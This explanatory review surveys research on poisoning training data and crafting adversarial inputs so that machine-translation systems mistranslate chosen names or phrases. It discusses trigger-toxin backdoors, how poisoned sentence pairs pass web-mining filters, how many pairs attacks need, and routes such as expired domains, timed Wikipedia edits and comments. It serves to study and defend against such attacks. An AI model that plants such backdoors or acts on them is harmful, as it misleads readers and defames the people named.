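# Poisoning and adversarial attacks that make machine translation mistranslate chosen names and phrases

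## What is targeted mistranslation, and where can an attacker intervene?

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text or speech from one language into another. Current systems learn to translate from very large collections of text, much of it from the public web, and then translate whatever users submit. In targeted mistranslation, an attacker deliberately causes a system to translate one chosen name or phrase wrongly while its other output stays normal.

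Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, give examples from a German-to-English system trained on manipulated data. The system translated a German question about what the EU is doing to help refugees in Turkey as a question about what the EU is doing to stop them. It also translated a sentence about four million euros of aid for refugees from the Central African Republic as one about money to stop refugees. The same system translated "refugees" correctly in a sentence about human rights, and "help" correctly in a sentence about helping immigrants. The error appeared only when the two words were used together, so a user who tested either word alone would have found nothing wrong.

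The trigger is the phrase in the input that causes the error, here the German for "help refugees". The toxin is the wrong wording that the attacker wants in the translation, here "stop". A backdoor is the hidden behaviour in the trained model that appears only when the trigger is present. Xu and colleagues' hypothetical attacker also wants the system to keep working normally otherwise. It should still translate the separate parts of the trigger and the toxin correctly, and its general quality should barely change.

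### How a translation system learns

A neural translation system is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, usually written θ. Given a source sentence x, the function assigns a probability to every possible target sentence y. It does this piece by piece, predicting each word (or fragment of a word) from the source sentence and from the words it has already produced:

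P(y | x; θ) = P(y₁ | x; θ) × P(y₂ | y₁, x; θ) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x; θ) × …

Training feeds in sentence pairs and adjusts θ to make the translations in those pairs as probable as possible. *Putting words into the system's mouth* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) states this objective as maximising the likelihood of the target sentence given the source.

That objective does not measure whether a translation is correct. A poisoned pair, whose translation somebody has altered, raises the probability of the toxin in the same way that a clean pair raises the probability of the correct translation of the trigger. Because each prediction depends on the whole source sentence, the model can learn "stop" for one combination of words and still produce "help" everywhere else. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found translation much harder to poison than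 the other language tasks they tried. They suggested as an intuitive reason that source and translation have a nearly one-to-one relation, which is difficult to break. They still got a German-to-English model to translate the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee".

Who can plant an error depends largely on where the text comes from. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system from Meta that covers more than 1,600 languages and uses most of the usual sources of text.

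Some parallel data (sentences paired with their translations) come from people. Meta's mix includes Bible translations, commissioned translations and Tatoeba, a collection of example sentences that volunteers write and translate. Other pairs are mined by software, which gathers text in two languages, represents each sentence as a point in a shared mathematical space, and pairs sentences whose points lie close together. Mining can pair two sentences even if nobody wrote one as a translation of the other.

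Monolingual data is text in one language with no translation. It is far more plentiful than translated text, and developers turn it into training pairs by back-translation. To improve a German-to-English system, they take English sentences from the web, run them through an English-to-German system, and train on the machine-made German with the original English as its translation. The system therefore learns to produce English that strangers wrote. *DIETA* (2026) generated over 350 million pairs this way from news and general web crawls for its Italian–English system. Meta used about 135 million back-translated sentences, starting from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

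Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It lets an organisation adapt a general system to legal or military text, for example, without paying to train one from scratch, and the finished system inherits whatever the earlier model had learned. Meta's system is based on Llama 3, a large language model, which is a model trained to continue text of all kinds, so its translations also draw on general web text. The same is true of entries to the field's main annual competition such as that of Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026). They describe their entry in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, and it uses large language models both to write and to judge the candidate translations.

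Languages differ greatly in how much of this material exists. Alastruey and colleagues call a language low-resource when it has fewer than about a million parallel documents, most of them single sentences. In 2021, Wang and colleagues expected attacks through monolingual text to work better on low-resource languages, because developers short of data are likely to use all the text they can find, even if its origin is doubtful. Their own low-resource test simulated the shortage by using less German text, so this was a reasonable guess rather than a finding.

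### Why a quality score misses one wrong name

Developers judge a translation system mostly by automatic scores. The best known, BLEU, measures how much the output overlaps with a human reference translation. It calculates the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, with a penalty for output that is too short, and is usually given on a scale from 0 to 100.

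Take an invented reference sentence, "The minister met Doctor Keller in the capital on Tuesday", and two outputs.

| Output | Right person? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The minister met Doctor Kessler in the capital on Tuesday | No | 66 |
| On Tuesday the minister held talks with Doctor Keller in the capital | Yes | 41 |

The translation that names the wrong person scores much higher because it matches the wording of the reference everywhere else. (The figures ignore capital letters.) Averaging over a whole test set then makes the small penalty for the wrong name even smaller. Suppose a test set has 1,000 sentences of twenty words, the system scores 41.1, and Keller appears in five of the sentences. Getting the name wrong all five times loses at most 5 matching words, 10 pairs, 15 triples and 20 runs of four, out of many thousands of each, so the score drops to 41.0. The scores of real poisoned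 systems change similarly little. A large system that Xu and colleagues trained scored 40.7 without poisoned pairs and between 40.4 and 40.8 with them.

Newer metrics use neural networks to compare meaning. They are better, but still weak on names. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022), Amrhein and Sennrich found that one of them, COMET, was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names, and that extra training on artificial examples did not fully fix this. According to *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026), BLEU fails to penalise a wrongly translated word, while the newer XCOMET and MetricX detect it reliably, but no metric reliably detects when one title or rank replaces another.

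Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, tested whether metrics detect wrong names. They replaced names in human reference translations with others of the same type (a painting by Vicente Siso became one by Pablo Picasso) and checked whether a system's unchanged output now scored worse, as it should. XCOMET and MetricX, the most robust metrics they tried, still scored the output higher against the falsified reference in 27% and 23% of segments. Older metrics did so far more often. Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects the swap, which seems a little strong for the best two. Their evidence on planted errors is also indirect, because they altered the reference rather than the system's output. Still, a metric that is wrong on about one in four segments can't be relied on to catch a single altered name.

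The attack success rate does reflect the attack, because it measures the share of test sentences containing the trigger whose translations use the attacker's wording. A defender has to know the trigger to compute it. Percentages from different papers are not always comparable, because researchers count success differently. Xu and colleagues require the exact malicious translation of the phrase, whereas *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) counts any translation that contains the attacker's phrase.

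### Changing what the system learns, or what it is given

An attacker can intervene at two points. They can tamper with the system's training, so that the error becomes part of the system, or they can leave the system unchanged and alter the text it is given to translate.

To tamper with the learning, an attacker needs control over some text that will end up in the training data, but little knowledge of the system. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the system's design, parameters or training method, and who cannot directly add to or edit the training set. This attacker can only publish web pages, and knows only that developers collect parallel data from the web. This is a black-box attack because the attacker has no access to the model's internals, which a white-box attacker would have. Poisoning monolingual data requires even less control, since the attacker supplies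 text in one language and the developer's own back-translation supplies the other half of the pair.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates data poisoning, where the victim trains the model on bad data, from model poisoning, where the attacker trains the model and hands it over finished. Model poisoning is the more demanding attack. The attacker has complete control of the training, but somebody then has to download and use the model. Both attacks threaten openly trained systems, which are built on data or model weights that outsiders can influence or publish.

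This route is worth the trouble because, once the error is in the model, it affects sentences the attacker has never seen, from any user who mentions the trigger. But the attacker has to plant the text before training and then wait, and may never learn whether it was included in the training data.

That reach depends on the trigger being something people naturally write, but some experiments use a nonsense string instead. *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022) includes a case in which the meaningless token "cf" in a German sentence produces an insult in the English translation. Since nobody would type "cf" before "immigrants" by accident, an attacker who relies on such a trigger must influence both the training data and the text being translated.

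The second route is an adversarial input, which is text or sound altered so that an untampered model translates it wrongly. The attacker needs no access to the training data but must write or alter the particular text or recording. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) tested two kinds of attacker on small research systems. The white-box attacker used knowledge of the model to calculate which character change would do most to cause a chosen error, while the black-box attacker changed characters at random. Random changes were nearly as good at lowering the general quality of a translation, but the white-box attacker did far better at removing or replacing one particular word. In one German sentence, misspelling the word for "psychotherapist" changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in the English translation.

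Commercial services keep their models secret, but an attacker can train a copy and use it to develop stronger, white-box attacks, which require access to a model's internals. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, submitted ordinary sentences to commercial translators and trained their own models to imitate the translations. They then searched those copies for harmful inputs and tested them on the real services. In April 2020, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in an English cry for help made Google's German output report 22°C instead of about 39°C. Large language models also allow prompt injection, in which the text contains instructions that the model follows instead of translating.

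### Inserted, replaced and missing words

Both routes can produce errors that insert, replace or omit words. The 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues illustrates the first two with a German sentence that means "We must help immigrants". Insertion gives "We must help illegal immigrants", which keeps the original content but adds a smear. Replacement gives "We must stop immigrants", which loses the original meaning. Wang and colleagues observe that replacement changes the meaning more but harms the sentence's quality less, which makes it harder to defend against. It is also harder for a reader who doesn't know the source language to notice, since an inserted insult may look out of place in a news report but "stop" does not.

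An attacker who omits text needs no toxin. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that dropping "not", "joked" or "kidding" is enough to corrupt a statement, and their attacker could remove a person's name. Wallace, Stern and Song found a string of odd words that, again in April 2020, made Microsoft's Bing translator leave out the string and everything after it, including a clause that gave a secret code. Such a translation contains no strange word to alert the reader. Fendley and colleagues note that nearly all published poisoning attacks on training data insert or substitute text, and they call deletion understudied.

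Translation systems that nobody has attacked make all of these errors too. *MAATS* (2025) describes a translation-checking system whose list of accuracy errors includes additions, mistranslations, omissions and wrong names, and every planted error would fit somewhere on that list. Ebrahimi and colleagues recount that in 2017 Facebook's translator confused two Arabic words that differ by one character and rendered "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. Commercial translators also omit words without being attacked. When the 2021 experimenters put the insult "reprobate" in front of Albert Einstein's name and ran the sentence through two such translators into three languages, five of the six translations dropped the insult.

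A correctly translated surrounding sentence also does not prove that an error was deliberate. In English-to-Korean translation, *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) found that how well known a name is affects the translation of the name itself but has no significant effect on the rest of the sentence. An obscure official's name may therefore be mistranslated in an otherwise correct sentence without an attack.

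Targeted mistranslations differ from ordinary errors in their cause, which a single translation seldom reveals. Testing the same name in new sentences will show whether the error is consistent, but a system nobody has tampered with can also consistently mistranslate a name that was rare in its training data. An error is more suspicious if it recurs only with one combination of words and also serves somebody's interest. To determine the cause, an investigator needs the original input, to check it for tampering, and a record of where the system's data and model came from and who changed them.

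## Can planted text get into the training data?

An attacker who can only publish web pages depends on the developer's software to bring the poisoned pairs into the training set. That software discards most of what it collects because the text is unreadable, repetitive or badly matched. A poisoned pair made from a good translation has none of these faults.

### From web page to sentence pair

HPLT is a public collection of web text for training translation systems and language models, and de Gibert, Nail and colleagues (2024), in *A New Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies*, document how they built it. Their raw material was 1.85 petabytes of pages from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. To find translations in it they used Bitextor, an open-source miner. They ended up with 96 million sentence pairs in 18 language pairs, all with English on one side.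 These are the main steps:

| Step | What the software does | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Archives the web pages it reaches | Nothing, but it misses sites that block it or that it never reaches |
| Text extraction | Takes the text out of each page and identifies the language | Pages with undesirable addresses or page code |
| Page matching | Translates the foreign page into English and looks for an English page with similar vocabulary | Pages with no counterpart |
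| Sentence alignment | Compares the machine translation with the English page, sentence by sentence | Sentences with no counterpart |
| Cleaning rules | Repairs encoding and spelling errors and applies simple rules to each pair | Obvious noise, wrong languages, vulgar language |
| Pair scoring | Uses a neural filter, Bicleaner AI, to score each pair from 0 (not a translation) to 1 | Pairs that score 0.5 or less |
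| Duplicate removal | Compares the remaining pairs, ignoring punctuation | Repeated pairs |

Each of these steps tests either the text itself or the match between two texts, and none checks who published a page or why. The rule against vulgar language comes closest to judging content. It might catch an obscene insult next to somebody's name, but it would not catch an ordinary word such as "stop".

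The matching also depends on the publisher's honesty. The software groups pages by website name to compare the German and English versions of the same site, so it checks an English sentence against a German page that the same person may have written. Other miners use different clues with the same weakness. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) describes a corpus called CCAligned, whose makers paired pages whose addresses differed only in a language code, and a site's owner chooses those addresses too.

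Filtering removes most candidate sentence pairs. ParaCrawl, a large public corpus made with Bitextor, kept about 278 million English–German lines out of nearly 10 billion, according to *Recovering document annotations for sentence-level bitext* (2024). *JParaCrawl* (2019) reports keeping 8.7 million of 27.7 million English–Japanese pairs, and still finding noisy pairs that the filter should have removed. Even heavy filtering offers little protection, though, if the attacker's pairs are better than those from the average web page.

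### A trial with a real miner

In 2020 Xu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pairs get through Bitextor. They downloaded 48 pairs of German and English news pages from the website of the UN refugee agency. They made 144 poisoned pairs by taking genuine translations from a public news corpus and changing "help refugees" to "stop refugees" on the English side. A third of these were short (3 to 10 English words), a third medium (20 to 30) and a third long (50 to 97). For each length in turn, they inserted one poisoned pair at a random place in their copy of each page pair and ran Bitextor. They set the filter, an older version of Bicleaner, to reject pairs that scored below 0.7, which is stricter than the 0.5 used for HPLT. As a control, they did the same with the unaltered translations.

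| Sentence length | Poisoned pairs that passed | Clean pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| Medium | 47.9% | 55.5% |
| Long | 17.3% | 23.6% |
| Average | 35.2% | 42.3% |

The miner rejected about 65% of the poisoned pairs and 58% of the clean ones, so the changed word accounts for only about seven percentage points of the rejection rate. The other rejections presumably happened because it is hard to align a sentence that doesn't belong in its article. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because with 48 pairs of each length it comes to only three or four sentences per group.

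An otherwise good sentence pair with one wrong word scores well because the score reflects the whole sentence. *A Japanese-Chinese Parallel Corpus Using Crowdsourcing for Web Mining* (2024) explains that the older Bicleaner relies on word-translation probabilities and statistical language models, which measure how likely a sequence of words is. A much simpler scorer could give each English word a mark for how likely it is to translate something in the German sentence, then average the marks. If ordinary words get 0.8, replacing one word in 25 with a word that gets zero lowers the average from 0.80 to 0.77, which is still above a threshold of 0.7. The language model would hardly lower the score either, since "stop refugees" is normal English.

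In Xu and colleagues' results, long poisoned pairs were about a quarter less likely to pass than clean pairs of the same length, and medium ones only about a seventh less likely. This doesn't fit their suggestion, which also follows from the reasoning above, that a changed word is hardest to detect in a long sentence. The difference may just be chance, given the small numbers.

Mined corpora also contain wrong names that nobody planted. Kreutzer and colleagues found an English sentence that names Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, paired with a Dutch one that names Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. The sentences have the same structure and nearly the same vocabulary, and the mining software had accepted them as translations.

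The trial covered one phrase, one well-resourced language pair and a filter that is now old. Bicleaner AI uses a multilingual language model instead of word-translation statistics, so it may be more sensitive to a reversed meaning. Later work has run filters on poisoned Malay–Javanese pairs, but nobody seems to have repeated the full trial, from web page to sentence pair, with a current miner. The surrounding text was also unusually good. An attacker can't edit the UN's website, so they would need to supply convincing bilingual pages.

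### Will a crawler collect the page?

Xu and colleagues also skipped crawling in the trial and gave the altered pages straight to the miner. They assumed that a crawler would have archived the pages, on the grounds that Common Crawl often archives blogs and other sites where anyone can publish. Two studies from 2026 give this assumption some support, although neither looked at parallel text.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for the output of tools that website owners use against AI companies. Some of these tools, known as tarpits, lead a crawler into an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time. Another, Poison Fountain, serves readable text and code with deliberate errors. Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026 contained 564 different documents from three of the eight public addresses that served such material. The researchers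 then searched part of FineWeb, a public training set made from Common Crawl, and found one tarpit page in the data from two crawls that had captured 36 pages of the same maze.

Common Crawl stores deliberately bad text, and a little of it reaches released training data. But the tools' developers ran all three of those addresses, which may make them unusually easy to find. The archive had no record of an independent site running Poison Fountain.

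Zhang and colleagues also ran Poison Fountain's text through the published filtering steps of three English datasets. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of it survived, depending on the dataset, and none of the filters removed it for its errors. Most of the rejections came from a rule that most words must contain a letter, and that rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often. The researchers also tested examples from three published poisoning attacks on other kinds of model, which survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for clean versions. That is close to the seven-point gap in the 2020 trial, which used different filters and a different kind of text.

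An attacker without a website could leave comments on other people's. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such comments would reach a training set, using simulated comments rather than posting any on live sites. Among 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4% carried comments. The researchers replaced these comments with their own text, and 71.9% of the replacements survived conversion to plain text. Of those, 5.5% survived the filters of Dolma 3, an openly documented training set. The chance for a page picked at random is the product of the three:

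0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Most attempts would fail because the page doesn't accept comments. On pages that do, an attempt has about a 4% chance of success. The true success rates are probably lower, since many sites block automated comments in ways that a stored copy of the page doesn't reveal. Graf and colleagues also found that planting text in advertisements doesn't work, because Common Crawl saves a page before the scripts that load the advertisements have run.

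These estimates apply to English text used to train language models. A comment in one language normally has no translation that a miner could pair with it, so this route is better suited to poisoning monolingual data than parallel data.

### Expired websites and well-timed edits

Filtering also fails if the text changes after somebody has checked it. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately, perhaps years after the list appeared. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that some of the domain names in these lists have since expired and anyone can buy them. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. The researchers looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none.

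This weakness is now partly fixed. Six of the datasets now publish a cryptographic hash of each item, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes, and the most popular download tool can check the hashes. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper still had none. Requiring a match can also discard much of the data, since only 1.1 million of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset still matched. The weakness matters less for translation, because corpora such as HPLT distribute the sentences themselves rather than a list of addresses.

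Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on datasets that copy a website at regular intervals. This attack is more relevant to translation, because developers mine Wikipedia for parallel sentences. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of all its articles on a predictable schedule, and a false edit made just before an article is copied stays in the snapshot even if editors undo it within minutes, as they usually do. The researchers estimated from past edits that an attacker could have put false text into 6.5% of English articles. By the same estimate, 22 of 35 other languages were more exposed than English, with rates of up to 25.3%. An attacker is unlikely to reach such rates in practice, because Wikipedia limits and bans accounts that make many bad edits.

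Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back until editors have had time to correct it. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem. Carlini and colleagues report fixes for the image datasets in the 2024 version of their paper, but none for Wikipedia. They had no comparable remedy for Common Crawl, because it has no editors to catch a false page and no trusted earlier copy to compare it with.

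### How much low-resource text is usable?

Quality control is weakest for the languages with the least text. In 2021 Kreutzer and colleagues had 51 volunteers inspect samples of up to 100 lines from 205 corpora in five public datasets, each corpus covering one language or language pair. The samples from 15 corpora contained no usable text, and in 87 less than half was usable. The average share of correct sentence pairs per language was 76% in ParaCrawl, 29% in CCAligned and 24% in WikiMatrix, which was mined from Wikipedia. Weighting each language by its amount of text raises these averages to 83%, 54% and 51%, so developers who test mainly on the languages with the most text can miss the problem.

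Many corpora were not in the language on the label. Much of the "Shona" text in one dataset was Kinyarwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, a language of Ghana. A parallel corpus labelled as Zambian Sign Language consisted of English sentences paired with copies of themselves. The percentages are rough because many volunteers didn't speak the language they were checking. The volunteers also had instructions to be lenient, so the true quality may be worse.

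Newer corpora are not clearly better. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, audited the text available for Lombard, a language with about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. The largest parallel corpus, NLLB, lists 8.7 million Lombard–English pairs, but 99 of the 100 sampled pairs were unusable. In HPLT 3.0, the latest release of that collection, 12% of the Lombard sample was correct, and much of the rest was in related languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. Small hand-translated or hand-checked corpora did far better, and one was 99% to 100% correct. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026), a study of South Slavic languages, also concludes that native speakers need to inspect web corpora by hand.

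This noise suggests that an attack would go unnoticed, though it isn't evidence that one has happened. A process that labels Romanian car advertisements as Lombard is not going to detect a changed surname. Stricter filtering can remove too much good data. When Kreutzer and colleagues applied a better language detector to the noisiest parts of CCAligned, the typical share of good sentences rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but the detector also threw out 77.5% of the good ones. Noise can also hurt the attacker, because a developer who reads a hundred lines of the Lombard corpus may well discard all of it, including any poisoned pairs.

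The smallest languages depend on very few sources. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a collection covering more than 1,000 languages and reports that, among over 500 languages inspected by hand, many have corpora that consist almost entirely of text from the Bible or Wikipedia. Low-resource corpora in the collection often have fewer than 20 documents. In a corpus of 20, one altered Wikipedia article is 5% of the documents a system learns from in that language.

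Machines write some of the text on the web. In the Lombard part of CulturaX, another large web collection, 93% of the sample was boilerplate, nearly all of it stub articles about towns and transport stops that bots had written for Wikipedia. There seems to be no direct measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how much web text is machine translated. The nearest is in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which reports a manual check of samples in 22 languages. About 10% of documents were marked as unnatural, and up to 30% in some languages. That label presumably covers clumsy machine translation along with other odd text. The pages date from 2012 to 2020, so they show little about the web since chatbots became common.

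The amount of published machine translation matters because it could spread a planted error. If a system has learned to get a name wrong and people publish its translations next to the originals, a miner can collect the wrong name as a new training pair without further effort from the attacker. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

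## How few poisoned sentence pairs does it take?

When a filter lets through a third of an attacker's sentence pairs, the attack can succeed only if those pairs are enough to change the translation. In published experiments, attacks have needed from 16 pairs to several thousand. The number depends partly on the size of the training set, and depends heavily on how often the same data contains correct translations of the trigger.

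Most of the evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who in 2020 trained many German-to-English systems on data with different amounts of poison. Besides the "help refugees" attack, they focused on one that turns "immigrant" into "illegal immigrant".

### Sixteen pairs in a small corpus

The researchers' smaller training set held about 197,000 sentence pairs from transcribed talks. To test the poison without correct translations to counter it, they first removed the 33 pairs that translated "immigrant" correctly. The phrase "help refugees" did not occur in the set. They then added poisoned pairs, from two to several thousand, and trained a new system for each amount. Each system translated new sentences containing the trigger, 5,000 for "immigrant" and 256 for "help refugees".

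With 16 poisoned pairs, "help refugees" came out as "stop refugees" in over 60% of the test sentences. Those pairs were 0.008% of that training set, about one in 12,000. The "immigrant" attack needed slightly more poisoned pairs, and its success rate climbed fastest between 16 and 32 pairs. Adding more pairs raised the success rate by less and less, although a few thousand brought it close to 100%.

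The system went through its training set 30 times, so the 16 examples exposed it to the planted translation 480 times. The correct translation never appeared in the training set.

General translation quality stayed about the same however much poison the training set contained. On sentences about immigrants, and on sentences that properly contain the word "illegal", BLEU tended to rise as the poison increased. Apart from the planted word, the poisoned pairs are good translations on the same subject, so they taught the system useful vocabulary. Xu and colleagues point out that the higher scores could mislead a developer into trusting the poisoned source more.

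### Competition with correct translations

Most training sets do contain correct translations of the trigger, and the system then has to learn from contradictory examples. A simplified calculation shows what to expect. Suppose the trigger appears in c clean pairs and p poisoned pairs, and nothing else in the sentences distinguishes the two kinds. The system gives the toxin some probability q. Since training makes the translations in the data as probable as possible, it pushes q towards the value that maximises

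p × log q + c × log(1 − q)

That value is q = p / (p + c), the poisoned share of the pairs that contain the trigger. A translation system normally outputs the wording to which it assigns the highest probability. On this account, an attack should fail while the poisoned pairs are a minority of that group and succeed once they are a majority, regardless of the size of the rest of the corpus.

Xu and colleagues tested how clean pairs compete with poisoned ones by adding 16, 128 or 1,024 clean pairs to the small training set along with the poison. With 16 clean pairs for "immigrant", the attack needed about twice as much poison to reach a success rate of around 80%. With 1,024 clean pairs for "help refugees", success rose most steeply between 512 and 1,024 poisoned pairs, where they report that doubling the poison made the attack more than five times as successful. This roughly matches the calculated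 turning point, an even split between clean and poisoned pairs.

The researchers concluded that the absolute numbers of clean and poisoned pairs matter more than the ratio between them. When they used equal numbers of each, the attack succeeded more often as both numbers grew. A likely reason is that a system trained on very few examples of a phrase often produces neither the correct translation nor the poisoned one. An attacker therefore needs enough pairs to teach the system the phrase at all, as well as enough to compete with the correct translation.

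### Two thousand pairs among 29.6 million

A corpus of 197,000 sentence pairs is tiny for commercial translation, so Xu and colleagues rebuilt the German-to-English system that won the field's main competition in 2019. They trained it on 29.6 million pairs, including 6,356 clean pairs for "immigrant". The success rates are averages over three runs, each with a different selection of poisoned and test sentences.

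| Poisoned pairs | Share of corpus | Share of pairs containing the trigger | Attack success rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | not measured | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.002% | 7% | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.003% | 14% | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 0.007% | 24% | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 39% | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 56% | 96.4% | 40.6 |

The second and third columns describe the same poison in very different terms. For the middle case, the two calculations are

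2,048 / 29,600,000 ≈ 0.007%

2,048 / (2,048 + 6,356) ≈ 24%

Papers on poisoning usually compare the number of poisoned pairs with the size of the whole training set, which makes the attack look surprisingly effective. But most of the 29.6 million pairs don't mention immigrants, so they offer no competing translation. Among the pairs that do mention immigrants, nearly one in four contained the planted error.

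Even so, the attack did better than the simplified calculation predicts. With 24% poisoned pairs, the toxin appeared in more than half of the translations, and with 39%, in nearly nine out of ten. The test design may be part of the reason. The researchers drew the poisoned pairs and the test sentences from one collection, then removed 3,512 of that collection's clean pairs from the corpus. The remaining clean pairs may have resembled the test sentences less than the poisoned pairs did, which would give the poison an advantage.

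Removing those pairs also left fewer clean pairs to counteract the poisoned ones. The original corpus had 9,868 clean pairs for "immigrant". If all of them had been kept, 2,048 poisoned pairs would have made up 17% of the total. An attacker facing the full corpus would probably have needed more poisoned pairs than the table indicates.

To get 2,048 pairs into a corpus, an attacker would also have to publish nearly 6,000 on the web if about 35% survive mining, as in the trial with Bitextor. Xu and colleagues describe 4,096 accepted pairs as highly costly because they might require dozens of web pages. Producing that many pages seems a modest obstacle for a government or anyone who can generate them automatically.

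The small and large experiments gave similar results at similar shares of the corpus. In the small one, 16 poisoned pairs (0.008% of the corpus) succeeded over 60% of the time, and in the large one, 2,048 pairs (0.007%) succeeded 53% of the time. The experiments differ in too many ways to show that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the corpus. The small system was learning a phrase with no clean pairs, while the large one was learning a word with thousands. Adding 16 clean pairs to the small corpus also made the attack harder, even though the poisoned percentage barely changed.

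A better test, which Xu and colleagues did not run, would take a phrase with no clean pairs, add poisoned pairs for it to corpora of different sizes, and count how many each corpus needs for the attack to work. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that for large language models, the number of poisoned samples needed hardly changes with the size of the dataset. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment on a dedicated translation system, or repeated the 2020 measurements on a current one.

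### Why rare and new names are most exposed

An attacker has an advantage when few people have written about the trigger, because fewer clean sentence pairs compete with the poisoned ones. Suppose a newly appointed deputy minister's name appears in ten clean pairs in the corpus. Ten poisoned pairs would then make up half of the system's training examples for that name, but less than 0.2% of the large system's examples for "immigrant".

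Xu and colleagues intended their test without clean pairs to represent terms missing from the training data, giving COVID-19 and rising politicians as examples. Developers train on a snapshot of the web, and somebody who became prominent shortly before the snapshot may appear in very little bilingual text. An attacker who publishes early could supply much of it.

A 2021 experiment by Wang and colleagues with poisoned English text shows how much it can matter how often a word appears in the training data. With 1,024 poisoned sentences in a small system, "Van Gogh" came out as "madman Van Gogh" 92% of the time, while "earth" became "flat earth" only 2.6% of the time. The training set's sentence pairs contained "earth" 117 times and "Van Gogh" six times. The toxin "flat" was also common in the data, so the difference isn't due to the trigger alone.

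Names make up a large share of the rare words in ordinary text. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) examined how a German-to-English system of that time handled words that were rare in its training data or absent from it. Names made up 40 of 100 absent words and 42 of 100 words that appeared exactly once. The system translated the absent words correctly about 60% of the time, but the words that appeared once only 52% of the time.

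Translation systems split unfamiliar words into fragments, and between languages with the same alphabet they can often copy a name across piece by piece, as this system did with the surname "Elabdellaoui". One example could be worse than none, perhaps because it disturbs this copying without teaching a reliable translation. Koehn and Knowles were not studying attacks, and the system is nearly ten years old, but the result suggests that how a system translates a rare name depends on very little evidence.

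Rarity has disadvantages for the attacker too. Fewer users will translate a sentence containing an obscure name, and a mistranslation is less useful to the attacker if readers already expect the system to get that name wrong. Defenders also need fewer verified clean pairs to protect a rare name than a common word. The most attractive target is probably a person whose name is rare in the training data but about to appear in many documents.

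### Tests on other names and other wrong words

Xu and colleagues also attacked ten names in the small corpus, using 32 poisoned pairs for each. For five organisations, including Google, CNN and Stanford University, the toxin was a fake web address after the name. For five people, including Aristotle and Albert Einstein, it was the word "fraud" before the name. They report that the attack was generally effective for all ten.

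Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023) tested an ordinary surname on larger corpora in *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*. They took English sentences containing "him" or "her", replaced the pronoun with "Brunson", and changed the corresponding word in the German translation to "Ossis", a slang term for East Germans that they chose as an insult. They poisoned about 900 pairs, or 0.02% of a corpus of 4.5 million. The insult then appeared in 90% of the translations of standard test sentences with the name inserted, and in 88% of the translations of 1,000 real tweets about people called Brunson. BLEU fell by 0.02.

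In an English-to-Czech corpus of a million pairs, the same percentage was only about 200 pairs, and the success rates were 81% and 90%. Chen and colleagues didn't test less than 0.02%, so smaller amounts may also have worked. The test was more realistic than most because the tweets weren't written for the experiment and the name could appear anywhere in the sentence.

A planted error can also spread to words that resemble the trigger. The system in this experiment split "Brunson" into "Brun" and "son". Poisoning that name alone never affected other words ending in "son", even with 10,000 poisoned pairs. When the researchers poisoned Brunson, Watson and Jackson together, they found 12 other words that produced the insult with 1,000 pairs per name, and 58 with 3,000 pairs per name. The examples they list are invented words such as "cyson" and "rememberson", which no user would type. Still,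 poisoning several similar names may cause unintended errors that could expose the attack.

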